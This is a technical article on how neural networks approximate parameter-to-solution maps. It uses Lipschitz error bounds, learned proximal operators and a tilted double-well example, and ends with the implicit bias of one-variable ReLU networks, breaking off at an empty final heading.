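# Implicit regularisation of neural networks and the smoothness of solution maps across a parameter

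## Solution maps, learned operators and implicit regularisation

A solution map is the function that takes a problem's parameter to its solution. The parameter may be the viscosity of a fluid, the load on a bridge or the weight of a penalty in an optimisation problem. Engineers and scientists often need solutions for thousands of parameters, and many now train neural networks to approximate the map so that they can evaluate the network quickly for each new parameter instead of running a solver again. They usually expect the network to work at parameters that were absent from its training data. The common reason for this expectation is that the true map is smooth and training tends to produce smooth functions, even when the training objective doesn't explicitly reward smoothness. Researchers call this effect of training implicit regularisation.

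### Solution maps and the networks that imitate them

A bookshelf 18 mm thick might sag 4 mm in the middle under 20 kg of books. If the parameter is the load, the solution map takes each load to the shape of the bent board. For moderate loads the sag is proportional to the load, so 10 kg gives 2 mm. If the parameter is thickness instead, the shape changes more sharply, because sag varies with the inverse cube of thickness. A 9 mm board under the same 20 kg sags 32 mm.

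The bent board has the shape that minimises its energy, and many other solutions are minimisers of something. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, defines the solution map in this way. With τ for the parameter and f for the objective, the definition reads

S(τ) = the y that minimises f(y; τ).

Amos adds that in most applications of the method the solution is unique and changes continuously with τ. For differential equations, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the name "parameter-to-solution map" and let τ stand for material properties, shapes, boundary values or forces. Language models drafted their survey, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs*, under human direction. Machine-learning papers also use "parameter" for the trainable numbers inside a network, so Amos calls τ the "context" to avoid confusion. Keeping "parameter" for τ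 and calling the trainable numbers "weights" is just as clear.

A learned operator is a network N that takes τ as input and returns an approximation of S(τ), with one set of weights for the whole family of problems. Once trained, it can save a lot of time. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

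Sometimes the parameter is a function. *Operator Learning* (Kovachki, Lanthaler and Stuart, 2024) gives the example of water in porous ground, where the parameter is the permeability at every point and the solution is the pressure head at every point. A neural operator is a network that maps functions to functions. In a DeepONet, a "branch" network turns measurements of the input function into coefficients, and a "trunk" network turns a location into the values of equally many basis functions. The prediction at that location is the sum of the coefficients times the basis functions. A Fourier neural operator (FNO) is a stack of layers. Each layer splits its input into waves, multiplies those below a cut-off frequency by trained weights and transforms the result back. It then adds a linear term computed point by point and applies a nonlinear function.

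Predicting at an unseen parameter is either interpolation or extrapolation. In *DeepM&Mnet for hypersonics* (2020), DeepONets predict the flow and chemistry behind a shock wave, with training data that cover Mach numbers from 8 to 10. Prediction at an unseen Mach number within that range is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. When there are several parameters, Zhang and colleagues use the convex hull of the training parameters as the boundary, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In the usual test of a learned operator, as Kovachki and colleagues describe it, the test parameters come from the region that the training distribution covers, so the test measures only interpolation. A low test error for the bookshelf between 0 and 30 kg is therefore no evidence about the error at 90 kg, where the board may snap.

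### Many functions fit the same data

A function's Lipschitz constant is its maximum steepness, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. The sag of the 18 mm board has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 mm per kilogram as a function of load. A function is Lipschitz if this ratio is bounded over its whole domain, and locally Lipschitz if it is bounded near every point. Sag as a function of thickness is only locally Lipschitz, because the curve grows steeper without limit as the board gets thinner. It is sixteen times as steep at 9 mm as at 18 mm. On a closed range such as 9 to 30 mm, the Lipschitz constant is the steepness at 9 mm.

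Suppose the parameter τ runs from 0 to 1 and the training data give the solution at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If a function fits these eleven points, adding A·sin(10πτ) to it leaves the training error unchanged for every choice of A, because the added wave is zero at every multiple of 0.1. Halfway between neighbouring training parameters, however, the old and new functions differ by |A|. With A = 1, the wave has slopes of up to 10π, or about 31.

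Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, formalise this situation. They define the worst-case error at a new point as the largest gap between the network and any admissible function that agrees with the data up to a tolerance. If every function is admissible, this error is infinite. Any guarantee away from the data therefore requires an assumption about the true map. If the network does predict well there, something other than the data must have steered training away from the functions with large waves.

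An explicit regulariser, such as a penalty on large weights, steers training towards some of the functions that fit the data and away from others. Implicit regularisation is a preference of this kind that arises without a penalty term in the loss. It comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser. Gradient descent, for example, moves the weights in steps of finite size, so it drifts away from the continuous downhill path that theorists often study in its place. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, found that this drift can act as a smoothness regulariser.

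Theorems about what networks can represent guarantee that some choice of weights approximates the map well. *A short tour of operator learning theory* (Brugiapaglia, Franco and Nelsen, 2026) points out that these theorems leave out training. A network large enough to represent the true map can usually also represent the map plus the wave.

### A bound from the nearest training parameter

If both the network and the true map are Lipschitz, a short argument limits the error at an unseen τ. Let τ₀ be the nearest training parameter, ε the network's error there, K the Lipschitz constant of the network and L that of the true map. Going from N(τ) to S(τ) by way of the values at τ₀ gives

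|N(τ) − S(τ)| ≤ |N(τ) − N(τ₀)| + |N(τ₀) − S(τ₀)| + |S(τ₀) − S(τ)|.

The first term on the right is at most K times the distance from τ to τ₀, the middle term is ε, and the last is at most L times the same distance. Hence

error at τ ≤ ε + (K + L) · |τ − τ₀|.

The difference of two Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than the sum of their constants. *Function Approximation with Randomly Initialized Neural Networks* (2023) proves this in two lines, and Ataei and colleagues call the version with K = L the "trivial" bound. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to gradients and notes that it uses nothing specific to neural networks. It also lists two practical obstacles: the Lipschitz constant of a trained network's gradient rarely has a closed form, and checking how well samples cover a region takes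 a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions.

If the training error is 0.01, K = L = 2, and the training parameters are 0.1 apart, then no point in the range is further than 0.05 from a training parameter, and the error is at most 0.01 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.21. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the true map rises with slope 2 to the midpoint between two training parameters and then falls with slope 2, while the network starts 0.01 below it, falls with slope 2 to the midpoint and then rises with slope 2. They are then exactly 0.21 apart at the midpoint.

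If the network equals the true map plus the earlier wave, sin(10πτ), K may be as large as 33. Even with zero training error, the bound at the midpoint is then about 1.8, while the actual error is 1. A preference for smooth functions can make K much smaller, but the data still impose a minimum. If the true solutions at two neighbouring training parameters differ by 0.15 and the network matches each to within 0.01, its output must change by at least 0.13 over a distance of 0.1, so K is at least 1.3. Implicit regularisation can remove steepness that the data do not require, but it has no effect on L.

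A much smaller error can be guaranteed when the true map has no sharp corners. Suppose that its second derivative never exceeds 2 in size, and that we join its exact values at the training parameters by straight lines. The classical error formula, which Ataei and colleagues use in a general form for splines, bounds the error by half the maximum size of the second derivative times the product of the distances to the two neighbouring training parameters. At the midpoint that is 1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With errors of 0.01 in the values, the total is at most 0.0125, far below 0.21. Halving the spacing halves the distance term of the Lipschitz bound but quarters the error of the straight lines. Reducing the distance term to 0.0025 would require a spacing of 0.00125, or 801 training parameters instead of eleven, and each additional parameter dimension would multiply the number needed for a given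 spacing.

The same gain applies to a network if its second derivative is also small. If the second derivatives of the network and its target are both at most 2 in size, the difference between the two functions has a second derivative of at most 4, and the same formula gives an error of at most 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. A low Lipschitz constant alone does not guarantee a small second derivative, since a zigzag can have a low Lipschitz constant and still have sharp corners.

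Outside the training range, the Lipschitz bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. At τ = 1.5, the nearest training parameter is 1, and the bound is 0.01 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.01. Reusing the exact solution at τ = 1 instead of the network's output would give an error of at most 1. Adding training data between 0 and 1 changes neither bound.

In experiments, networks often extrapolate better than the upper bound suggests. In *DeepM&Mnet for hypersonics*, networks with more training trajectories extrapolated better in Mach number, although the additional trajectories did not widen the range. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026), designs slightly outside the training range even had lower errors than those inside it. Further out the errors grew, apparently faster for DeepONets than for FNOs. The bound is compatible with these results but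 does not explain them. The results in *One Operator to Rule Them All?* (2026) are closer to what the bound suggests. As the mean of the boundary values moved away from the training distribution in either direction, the relative L2 error (the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the true solution) grew smoothly, and even modest shifts increased it substantially.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, offer an explanation for the more favourable results. They note that bounds built on the sum of the two Lipschitz constants are informative only for small shifts, so they study holomorphic maps, a much smoother class that extends to complex values of the parameter and remains differentiable there. For suitable maps of this class, they prove that the error outside the training range also goes to zero as the number of training samples grows,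 out to a distance that depends on how far the complex extension reaches. Their proof covers specially constructed networks whose design uses the size of the test region. Ordinary networks behaved similarly in their experiments, but the error fell more slowly outside the training range. For a function of six variables that describes an electrical circuit, the error fell as the number of samples to the power −0.4 inside the training range, and −0.19 when they widened the test range by 30 per cent in every variable.

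### Three claims in one

The expectation that networks will generalise across a parameter is often stated informally. In *Learning Proximal Operators to Discover Multiple Optima*, Li, Aigerman and colleagues (2022) give it as a one-sentence intuition that the implicit regularisation of networks "aligns well" with the regularity of the map they wanted to learn. The error bound shows that this intuition combines several claims, because K, L and the distance each need separate support.

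One claim is that training produces smooth functions, so K stays near the minimum the data allow. The claim concerns the architecture, initial weights and optimiser, and an experimenter can test it on data that do not come from a physical problem.

Another is that the true map is smooth, with a small L or, better, small higher derivatives. We settle this by analysing the equation or the optimisation problem, not the network. The answer can change within one family, as it does for the bookshelf when the board gets thin.

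The remaining claim is that the network and the map must be smooth in the same directions and in the same measure of distance. Suppose that someone records the sag of the shelf over a spring in which books accumulate while the room warms up. Load, temperature and sag, each rescaled, rise in step from 0 to 1, but the sag actually depends on the load alone. The true map is then very smooth. But the flattest linear function through these data is half the load plus half the temperature, and for a full shelf in a cold room it predicts 0.5 where the correct answer is 1. (Load and temperature are each within their recorded range here, but the pair lies outside the convex hull of the data, which is only a line.) If the temperature is instead recorded on a scale from 0 to 10, the flattest linear function attributes nearly everything to temperature, and its prediction drops to about 0.01. Both functions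 fit the data perfectly, and changing the unit of temperature is enough to change which one is flattest.

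## The learned proximal operator

Li and colleagues wrote their sentence about implicit regularisation while working on problems with several solutions. A photograph may contain many objects, and a machine part may have many planes of symmetry. If each of these is a minimum of an objective f(y; τ), a network that maps τ to a single answer will miss most of them. Li and colleagues instead trained a network to carry out one step of a solver. The network takes both the current position and τ as inputs, so different starting positions can lead to different solutions.

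### A solver step learned without solved examples

The step they chose is the proximal operator. For a position x and a parameter τ, it is

prox(x; τ) = the y that minimises f(y; τ) + (λ/2) · |y − x|².

The added term penalises distance from x, with weight λ > 0. A larger λ keeps the output closer to x. Applying the operator repeatedly gives the proximal-point algorithm. If the algorithm starts near a local minimum around which f behaves like a convex function, it converges to that minimum, and does so faster when λ is small.

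Every exact evaluation of the operator is an optimisation problem of its own, so a network Φ(x, τ) that approximates it could save a lot of work. The obvious way to train Φ would be to solve many of these problems first and use the answers as training data. Li and colleagues avoid that cost by inserting the network's output into the objective:

loss = average over x and τ of [ f(Φ(x, τ); τ) + (λ/2) · |Φ(x, τ) − x|² ].

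For each pair of x and τ, the bracket is smallest when Φ(x, τ) equals prox(x; τ). The proximal operator therefore minimises the average, and training needs only the objective and its gradient. Each training step uses 32 parameters and 256 positions. Some of the positions are outputs of the partly trained network, because training on uniformly random positions alone may not teach it to refine a point already close to a solution.

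To solve a new problem, we scatter random starting points over the search region and apply the trained network to each a few times. We need only τ for this, and no longer need the objective. In object detection, τ is an image, which an encoder network trained together with Φ first turns into a list of numbers.

Li and colleagues introduce the intuition when they choose a neural network for Φ. They support it with two observations about the true operator. For a fixed τ, it is 1-Lipschitz in x wherever f is convex. And because f changes continuously with τ, the operator "should not change too much" either. They give no separate argument for the other half of the intuition, that training yields a network of matching smoothness.

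### How steep the true operator can be

A function f is ξ-weakly convex if f(y) + (ξ/2)·|y|² is convex. For a function with second derivatives, this means its curvature is nowhere below −ξ. If λ is greater than ξ, the penalty outweighs any negative curvature in f, so the sum that defines the operator has curvature of at least λ − ξ everywhere and therefore exactly one minimum.

A short calculation turns this into a Lipschitz constant. Let p be the output for position x and q the output for position x′, with the same τ. The gradient of the sum is zero at each minimum, so

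∇f(p) + λ(p − x) = 0 and ∇f(q) + λ(q − x′) = 0.

Subtract one equation from the other and take the inner product with p − q. By weak convexity, the two gradients of f contribute at least −ξ|p − q|². What remains is (λ − ξ)|p − q|² ≤ λ|x − x′| · |p − q|, and hence

|prox(x; τ) − prox(x′; τ)| ≤ λ/(λ − ξ) · |x − x′|.

If the function is convex, ξ is 0 and the constant is 1, which agrees with the first observation. *Local convergence of an inexact proximal algorithm for weakly convex functions* (2023) gives the same constant in a different notation, where the step size is 1/λ.

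The argument for τ is almost identical. Keep x fixed and let p and q be the outputs for τ and τ′. The two gradient conditions now contain different functions, and the difference between those functions takes the place of the difference in position:

|prox(x; τ) − prox(x; τ′)| ≤ |∇f(q; τ) − ∇f(q; τ′)| / (λ − ξ).

If the gradient of f changes by at most G per unit of τ, the operator has a Lipschitz constant of at most G/(λ − ξ) in τ. This constant is the L in the error bound from the nearest training parameter.

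The second observation required only that f change continuously. If we know only that the values of f change by at most δ between τ and τ′, comparing the two sums at p and q gives |p − q| ≤ √(2δ/(λ − ξ)). The operator is still continuous, but with λ − ξ = 1, a change of 0.0001 in f could move its output by 0.014. If λ is smaller than ξ, neither bound holds, and the operator may jump even though f changes continuously.

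### A tilted double well

The function f(y; τ) = (y² − 1)²/4 + τy has two valleys near y = −1 and y = 1, with a ridge between them, and τ tilts the whole landscape. Its second derivative is 3y² − 1, which is lowest at y = 0, so ξ = 1. Its gradient is y³ − y + τ, so G = 1. Setting the gradient of the full sum to zero gives

y³ + (λ − 1)y = λx − τ.

For λ greater than 1, the operator's output at x = 0 and τ = 0 is y = 0. Differentiating there gives a slope of −1/(λ − 1) in τ and λ/(λ − 1) in x, so this example attains both bounds. The slopes in τ and x have sizes 1 and 2 when λ = 2, and 10 and 11 when λ = 1.1. The steep part is narrow. For λ = 1.1 and x = 0, the output falls from 0.39 to −0.39 as τ goes from −0.1 to 0.1, an average slope of about −4.

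At λ = 1 and x = 0, the output is minus the cube root of τ, which is continuous but has infinite slope at τ = 0. For other functions, the operator jumps in this borderline case. *Continuous Relaxation of Discontinuous Shrinkage Operator* (2024) shows how to remove such a jump when ξ = 1 and λ = 1. Dividing the function by 1 + δ has the same effect as raising λ to 1 + δ, and gives the operator a Lipschitz constant of 1 + 1/δ. With δ = 0.1, the constant is 11, the same as for the double well.

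With λ = 0.5, the point y = 0 becomes a local maximum of the sum, and the minima lie at −0.71 and 0.71. As τ rises through zero, the output jumps from 0.71 to −0.71, a distance of about 1.41. The plain minimiser of f, which corresponds to λ = 0, jumps by 2. A continuous network can't reproduce either jump, and near the one at λ = 0.5 its error must be at least 0.7 somewhere, however much data it was trained on. Such jumps also occur in statistics. The penalty in *Proximal Iteration for Nonlinear Adaptive Lasso* (2024) can give the proximal problem two global minima, and the proximal operator is discontinuous where this happens.

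### Gentle steps that add up to a steep map

The method applies the operator repeatedly, and the Lipschitz constants of successive steps multiply. With λ = 2 and no tilt, each step near the ridge doubles the distance from it, so a start at 0.001 moves to 0.002 and then to 0.004. After fifteen steps it has reached 0.98, and a start at −0.001 has reached −0.98. The average slope of the fifteen-step map between these two starts is about 980, although no single step has a slope above 2.

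The same happens in τ. From a start at x = 0, each step doubles the displacement so far and adds the direct effect of the tilt. At τ = 0 the slope has size 1 after one step, 3 after two and 2ᵏ − 1 after k steps, which is 1,023 after ten. For a general objective, the corresponding upper bound after k steps is

(G/ξ) · [ (λ/(λ − ξ))ᵏ − 1 ].

A larger λ makes each step less steep but also shorter. With λ = 11, distances from the ridge grow by only 10 per cent per step, so a start at 0.001 needs nearly 70 steps to get halfway to the valley, instead of about ten. The combined map over those steps is about as steep as with the smaller λ. Any procedure that sends −0.001 and 0.001 to different valleys must produce a map this steep, whatever the size of its steps.

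The curvature at the valley floors is 2, so with λ = 2 each step there halves the distance to the floor. Small errors in a learned operator therefore shrink near the floors, whereas they grow near the ridge. The floors also move slowly with τ, at a rate of 0.5 when τ is near zero.

This makes the starting position a useful input. A start at x = 0.5 leads to the right-hand valley until τ reaches 0.375, and only then does the final answer jump, from 0.65 to −1.15. The plain minimiser switches valleys at τ = 0. The extra input has moved the jump to the border between the regions from which each valley attracts starts, and away from that border the answer varies smoothly with τ. (Learned solvers for electrical power flow use a starting point in a similar way.)

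When the solutions form a continuous curve, the curvature along it is zero, so a step leaves distances along the curve unchanged. Errors in that direction do not shrink, so they can accumulate over repeated steps. Li and colleagues found that applying the network too many times could make the solutions on such a curve collapse together. They suspect that training included too few positions close to the curve. *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations* (2025) studies the convergence of repeatedly applied maps that may expand distances by a limited amount, including proximal operators of some weakly convex functions.

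### Five benchmarks

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a "gradient operator" with the same architecture to match the result of ten gradient descent steps, or one step in the symmetry benchmark, where gradients took a lot of computation. As a reference, they also ran gradient descent on individual problems from many random starts, which solves for one τ at a time and must be rerun for each new one.

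In the first benchmark, τ holds the six coefficients of a conic section, and the solutions are the points on the curve. The training set had about a million curves. The learned proximal operator produced sharper curves than the gradient operator and needed five applications instead of 100. It used λ = 0.1, far below what the theory requires. For the unit circle, the objective is (r² − 1)², where r is the distance from the centre, and its curvature at the centre is −4. The exact operator at λ = 0.1 is therefore discontinuous there and sends points on opposite sides of the centre to opposite sides of the circle.

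In the sparse-recovery benchmark, the task is to recover eight numbers, half of them zero, from four noisy measurements. Here τ consists of the weight and the exponent of a penalty that favours zeros. The objective isn't weakly convex, yet the network often found lower values than direct gradient descent while taking steps 10,000 times as large. Li and colleagues also tested a variant with a penalty whose curvature stays above −4. The setup was the same, hence λ = 10, and both Lipschitz constants are finite. The derivations above give at most 1.7 in x and about 0.9 in τ. On the four test problems they show for this variant, the network performed about as well as direct gradient descent and much better than the gradient operator.

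The max-cut benchmark asks for a division of a graph's eight vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight, and τ lists the 28 edge weights. The network works on a weakly convex, continuous version of the problem. It found 18 different maximum cuts for one of the graphs. The symmetry benchmark uses 3D scans of mechanical parts as parameters and planes of reflection as solutions. In both benchmarks, the proximal operator agreed with the reference solutions more closely than the gradient operator did.

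These benchmarks differ in how densely the training parameters cover the range. The 1,024 parameters for sparse recovery would fill a grid with 32 values along each of two axes. A million conic sections would allow about ten values along each of six axes, and a million graphs would allow fewer than two along each of 28. An unseen sparse recovery penalty therefore has close neighbours in the training set, but a typical unseen graph with random weights doesn't, so the bound from the nearest training parameter can't explain the success on max-cut. The network must have learned some structure that the graphs share, which a low Lipschitz constant alone would not provide.

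Object detection was the largest test. Li and colleagues used photographs from the COCO dataset with at most ten objects and ignored the objects' types. The objective is the distance from a candidate box to the nearest true box. In the table, precision is the share of predicted boxes that match an object, and recall is the share of objects matched by a predicted box. Faster R-CNN is a specialised detector that was also trained on the objects' types, and the percentage is the confidence a prediction needs to count.

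| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Learned proximal operator | 0.817 | 0.442 |
| Learned gradient operator | 0.508 | 0.282 |
| Network that always predicts 20 boxes | 0.139 | 0.577 |
| Faster R-CNN, 80 per cent | 0.778 | 0.650 |
| Faster R-CNN, 95 per cent | 0.887 | 0.515 |

The proximal operator beat the gradient operator on both measures and came fairly close to Faster R-CNN with 40.7 per cent fewer weights, although it missed more than half of the objects. (The network with 20 boxes could not have exceeded a precision of 0.5 on images with at most ten objects.)

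The smoothness argument doesn't apply to this objective. Halfway between two true boxes, the distance to the nearest one has a sharp upward-pointing crease, and no finite ξ makes such a function weakly convex. Because all coordinates lie between 0 and 1, one step at λ = 1 is enough to move every coordinate all the way to a true box. The exact operator therefore sends each candidate to the nearest true box, so it is a step function of the candidate's position. The network learned a useful approximation to this function.

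### What the theorem and the appendices leave open

Li and colleagues prove that training can succeed even though the loss is nonconvex in the weights. They assume that f is differentiable and ξ-weakly convex, with ξ below λ, and that its gradient is Lipschitz. If the number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of training pairs, gradient descent from random initial weights reaches the lowest possible loss with high probability. They also show that the network's mean squared error on the training pairs is at most 2/(λ − ξ) times the excess loss, because an output at distance d from the true minimum raises the bracket in the loss by at least (λ − ξ)d²/2. In the double well, an excess loss of 0.001 allows a typical error of 0.045 for λ = 2 and 0.14 for λ = 1.1.

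This theorem covers only training pairs. In the bound ε + (K + L)·|τ − τ₀|, the theorem limits the error ε at the training points and the derivation above limits L, but neither limits K, the steepness of the network between training parameters. The prediction that the network will work at a new τ therefore still rests on the intuition.

The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions. Li and colleagues trained with small random batches and the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent, and their network has additional connections that skip layers. The theorem requires a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, but the network uses rectified linear units, which have a kink. Several objectives aren't weakly convex or lack a Lipschitz gradient, and in some cases they chose a small λ to take larger steps. They acknowledge most of these gaps and report good results. Those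 results are evidence that the method works outside the theorem's conditions, but they can't confirm an explanation that relies on the operator being smooth, because it often wasn't.

None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, isolates implicit regularisation. The two learned operators share an architecture, so comparing them shows the effect of a different target and loss. A test of the intuition would keep the target fixed, vary the initial weights, the optimiser or the network width, and measure how the output behaves between training parameters. Where Li and colleagues describe how they chose the test parameters in the first three benchmarks, they drew them from the training distribution, so these benchmarks test interpolation.

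Two appendix experiments come closer, although each uses only one τ. In the first, the target is the proximal operator of the sum of absolute values. This operator has a known formula and is 1-Lipschitz. The network converged to it in 2 to 32 dimensions, faster in the lower ones. The second experiment uses a landscape of cosine waves in the plane, with a grid of equally deep minima and ξ ≈ 395. The network found every minimum with λ = 400, missed the outer ring with λ = 10, and missed most of the grid with λ = 1 or 0.

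The solutions missing at λ = 1 and λ = 10 are errors of the network, since the exact operator sends each start close to the nearest minimum and would have found the whole grid at these values too. The network failed where the operator jumps, which fits the intuition, but lowering λ below ξ also makes the training loss nonconvex in the network's output, so training may have got stuck instead. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Even in the successful case, with λ = 400, the operator wasn't especially smooth, as its Lipschitz constant in x is 400/5.2, or about 77.

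### Proximal operators by construction

Later work relies less on implicit regularisation. In *What's in a Prior?*, Fang, Buchanan and Sulam (2023) built networks that are proximal operators for every choice of weights. They applied these networks to image restoration, where a common algorithm alternates between fitting the measurements and applying a proximal operator that removes noise. Many researchers replace that operator with a trained denoising network. In general, such a network isn't the proximal operator of any function, so the algorithm may have no objective to minimise and no guarantee of converging.

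Gribonval and Nikolova proved that a continuous map is the proximal operator of some function, possibly nonconvex, exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function. Fang and colleagues apply this theorem to a network that outputs a single number. They keep the weights between its layers non-negative and use a convex, increasing activation function, which makes the output convex in the input. The gradient of this network is their "learned proximal network". They prove that a standard restoration algorithm using it converges under conditions that a user can check.

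In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function never decreases, which rules out oscillation between data points. If the true operator and the network both never decrease, and they agree at two neighbouring training positions where the outputs differ by 0.15, their error in between is at most 0.15. This bound does not depend on a Lipschitz constant. The constraint still permits steep functions, which are needed because the double-well operator can jump, although it never decreases in x. Only the proximal operators of convex functions must also be 1-Lipschitz.

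The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Fang and colleagues measured the quality of deblurred portraits by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. In the easiest of four settings their network reached 33.0 decibels, the same as the best competitor, and in the other three it was within 0.2 decibels of the best. Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* that the function behind the operator is only implicit, which makes the value of the objective hard to track while the algorithm runs.

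That best competitor, Prox-DRUNet, is only approximately a proximal operator. Its design requires a correction term with a Lipschitz constant below 1, which training enforces through a penalty. Even when the constant is below 1, the whole step can stretch distances by a factor of almost 2. *From stability of Langevin diffusion to convergence of proximal MCMC* (2025) applied Prox-DRUNet many times inside an algorithm that draws random samples of possible images. Some regions of the image drifted far outside the valid brightness range, and repeating the run with different random noise spoiled a different region. A large search over settings found none that fixed the problem. The paper instead used a denoiser trained to be the proximal operator of a convex function, whose steps can't stretch distances. These results are what we would expect if constants above 1 multiply over many steps, but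 the experiments don't establish the cause.

The networks of Fang and colleagues take no τ as input, so their guarantee concerns only the position x. The noise level in training still acts like a parameter, because it sets the strength of the penalty that the network learns. In *Learning Affine-Equivariant Proximal Operators*, Savir, Fang and Sulam (2026) trained networks at a noise level of 0.1 and tested them at others. They built in a symmetry, so that doubling the contrast of the input doubles the contrast of the output, and making the input uniformly brighter does the same to the output. An image with noise of 0.2 is the same as a half-contrast image with noise of 0.1, multiplied by two, so the symmetry turns an unfamiliar noise level into a familiar one on a fainter image. The symmetric network performed worse than the ordinary one at the training level, where the symmetry only restricts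 it, but much better at other levels. Its ability to extrapolate came from a known property of the problem that the designers had built into the architecture.

### Guarantees for whole families of problems

Kratsios, Neufeld and Schmocker (2025), in *Neural Operators Which Certifiably Simultaneously Solve Infinitely Many Convex Programs*, go further and guarantee the result for every problem in a family. Each problem is to minimise the sum of two convex functions, one shared by the whole family and one that varies and acts as the parameter. Each layer of their neural operator estimates the gradient of the varying function from its values at a few points, takes a gradient step and then applies the proximal operator of the shared function. An explicit recipe sets all the weights, so the guarantee does not depend on implicit regularisation. For a given tolerance, the depth grows in inverse proportion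 to the permitted gap in the objective, while the width grows only logarithmically as that gap shrinks.

Their guarantee concerns almost optimal solutions, because the exact solution map may be discontinuous even for convex problems. For example, when minimising τy for y between −1 and 1, the exact solution jumps from 1 to −1 as τ rises through zero. Ten gradient steps of size 1 from y = 0, each followed by projection onto the permitted interval, give −10τ, cut off at −1 and 1. This map is continuous, with a slope of at most 10 in magnitude, and its objective value is never more than 0.025 above the minimum. Halving the permitted gap doubles the slope. The map can be continuous and almost optimal because, near τ = 0, every point between the two candidate solutions has an objective value close to the minimum. This doesn't hold in the double well, where the point between the valleys is the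 top of a ridge.

Other designs keep more of a classical solver. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) trains only settings such as step sizes, and warns that a solver can lose its convergence guarantee when learned steps replace its own. *Greedy Learning to Optimize with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) penalises departures from ordinary gradient descent, which allows a proof of convergence on functions not seen in training. In *Machine Learning-Assisted High-Dimensional Matrix Estimation*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026) do replace proximal steps with neural networks, in a solver for covariance matrices, and prove that the modified solver converges.

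For nonconvex problems, the jumps can also be built into the model. *Parametric Nonconvex Optimization via Convex Surrogates* (2026) approximates the objective by the lowest of several learned functions, each built around a convex function. A solver minimises all of them in parallel and picks the best result. For the double well, two such functions could roughly fit the two valleys. Each function's minimum would move smoothly with τ, and the jump would come from picking the lower minimum, so neither function would have to change steeply with τ.

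## ReLU networks of one variable

The theorem of Li and colleagues sets no limit on K, the steepness of the network. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, theorists have found formulas for the functions that training favours. These networks are worth studying because we can calculate what the preference for smooth functions predicts at an unseen parameter. For deep networks, researchers usually have to measure the steepness instead.

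A rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A two-layer ReLU network with input τ is the function

f(τ) = c + Σ wᵢ · max(0, aᵢτ + bᵢ),

where the aᵢ, bᵢ, wᵢ and c are the weights. Each unit in the sum is zero on one side of the point −bᵢ/aᵢ and a sloping line on the other. The graph of f therefore consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, and the slope changes by wᵢ|aᵢ| at the kink of unit i. The integral of |f''| measures how much f bends in total. For a function made of straight pieces it is the sum of the sizes of all slope changes.

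### Small weights and total bending

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, asked how large the weights must be to represent a given function. They measured weight size as half the sum of the squares of all aᵢ and wᵢ, excluding the bᵢ and c, and allowed any number of units.

Doubling aᵢ and bᵢ while halving wᵢ leaves the function unchanged but alters this cost. The unit's share of the cost, (aᵢ² + wᵢ²)/2, is never less than |aᵢwᵢ| and equals it when aᵢ and wᵢ have the same size. The cheapest way to make a kink thus costs exactly the size of its slope change. Summed over all kinks, this gives the integral of |f''|. A straight line has no kinks but still needs units to produce its slope, so the full formula has a second term:

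minimal cost = the larger of ∫|f''| and |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)|.

For f(τ) = τ, the integral is zero and the second term is 2, which is the penalty for two units that each produce half of the line.

If the network must pass through given points, joining them with straight lines always achieves the minimal cost. Other functions may achieve it too, because a slope that rises gradually from 1 to 2 adds as much to the cost as one that rises abruptly. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on the same ten points. Both reached the minimal cost of 4.35 but represented different functions.

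These results assume an explicit penalty on the weights, so they describe implicit regularisation only if training keeps the weights small without the penalty. Even with the penalty, training may not reach the minimum. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) therefore analyses training by gradient descent with added noise and a penalty on large weights. In a suitable limit, the second derivative of the trained function is zero except at a few points, or on a few hyperplanes if there are several inputs. Many units end up with the same kink, so a wide network behaves like a narrow one.

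### Four points and a jump

Suppose the training values are 0, 0, 1 and 1 at τ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The straight-line interpolant has slopes 0, 1 and 0, so its slope rises by 1 at τ = 1 and falls by 1 at τ = 2, and its integral of |f''| is 2. Every other interpolant has a larger integral. Its average slopes over the three intervals must still be 0, 1 and 0, so its slope must rise by at least 1 and fall by at least 1. Adding the wave sin(πτ), which is zero at all four points, would raise the integral from 2 to at least 16.8.

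A function could also stay at 0 for part of the gap between 1 and 2, climb to 1 on a ramp of slope s and stay there. Its penalty is 2s. Since s is at least 1, the penalty is smallest when the ramp fills the whole gap, and it grows without limit as the ramp approaches a jump.

The straight-line interpolant predicts 0.5 at τ = 1.5. This is a good prediction if the true map is a gentle slope. If the true map instead jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere in the gap, the correct value at 1.5 is either 0 or 1, so the prediction is off by 0.5. No method can guarantee a smaller error from these four values alone, because both answers fit them. But 0.5 can be worse than a wrong guess of 0 or 1, just as the ridge of the double well is worse than either valley. Even if more training data shrink the gap to 0.01, the straight line across it has a slope of 100 and still predicts 0.5 in the middle.

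### Wide networks and splines

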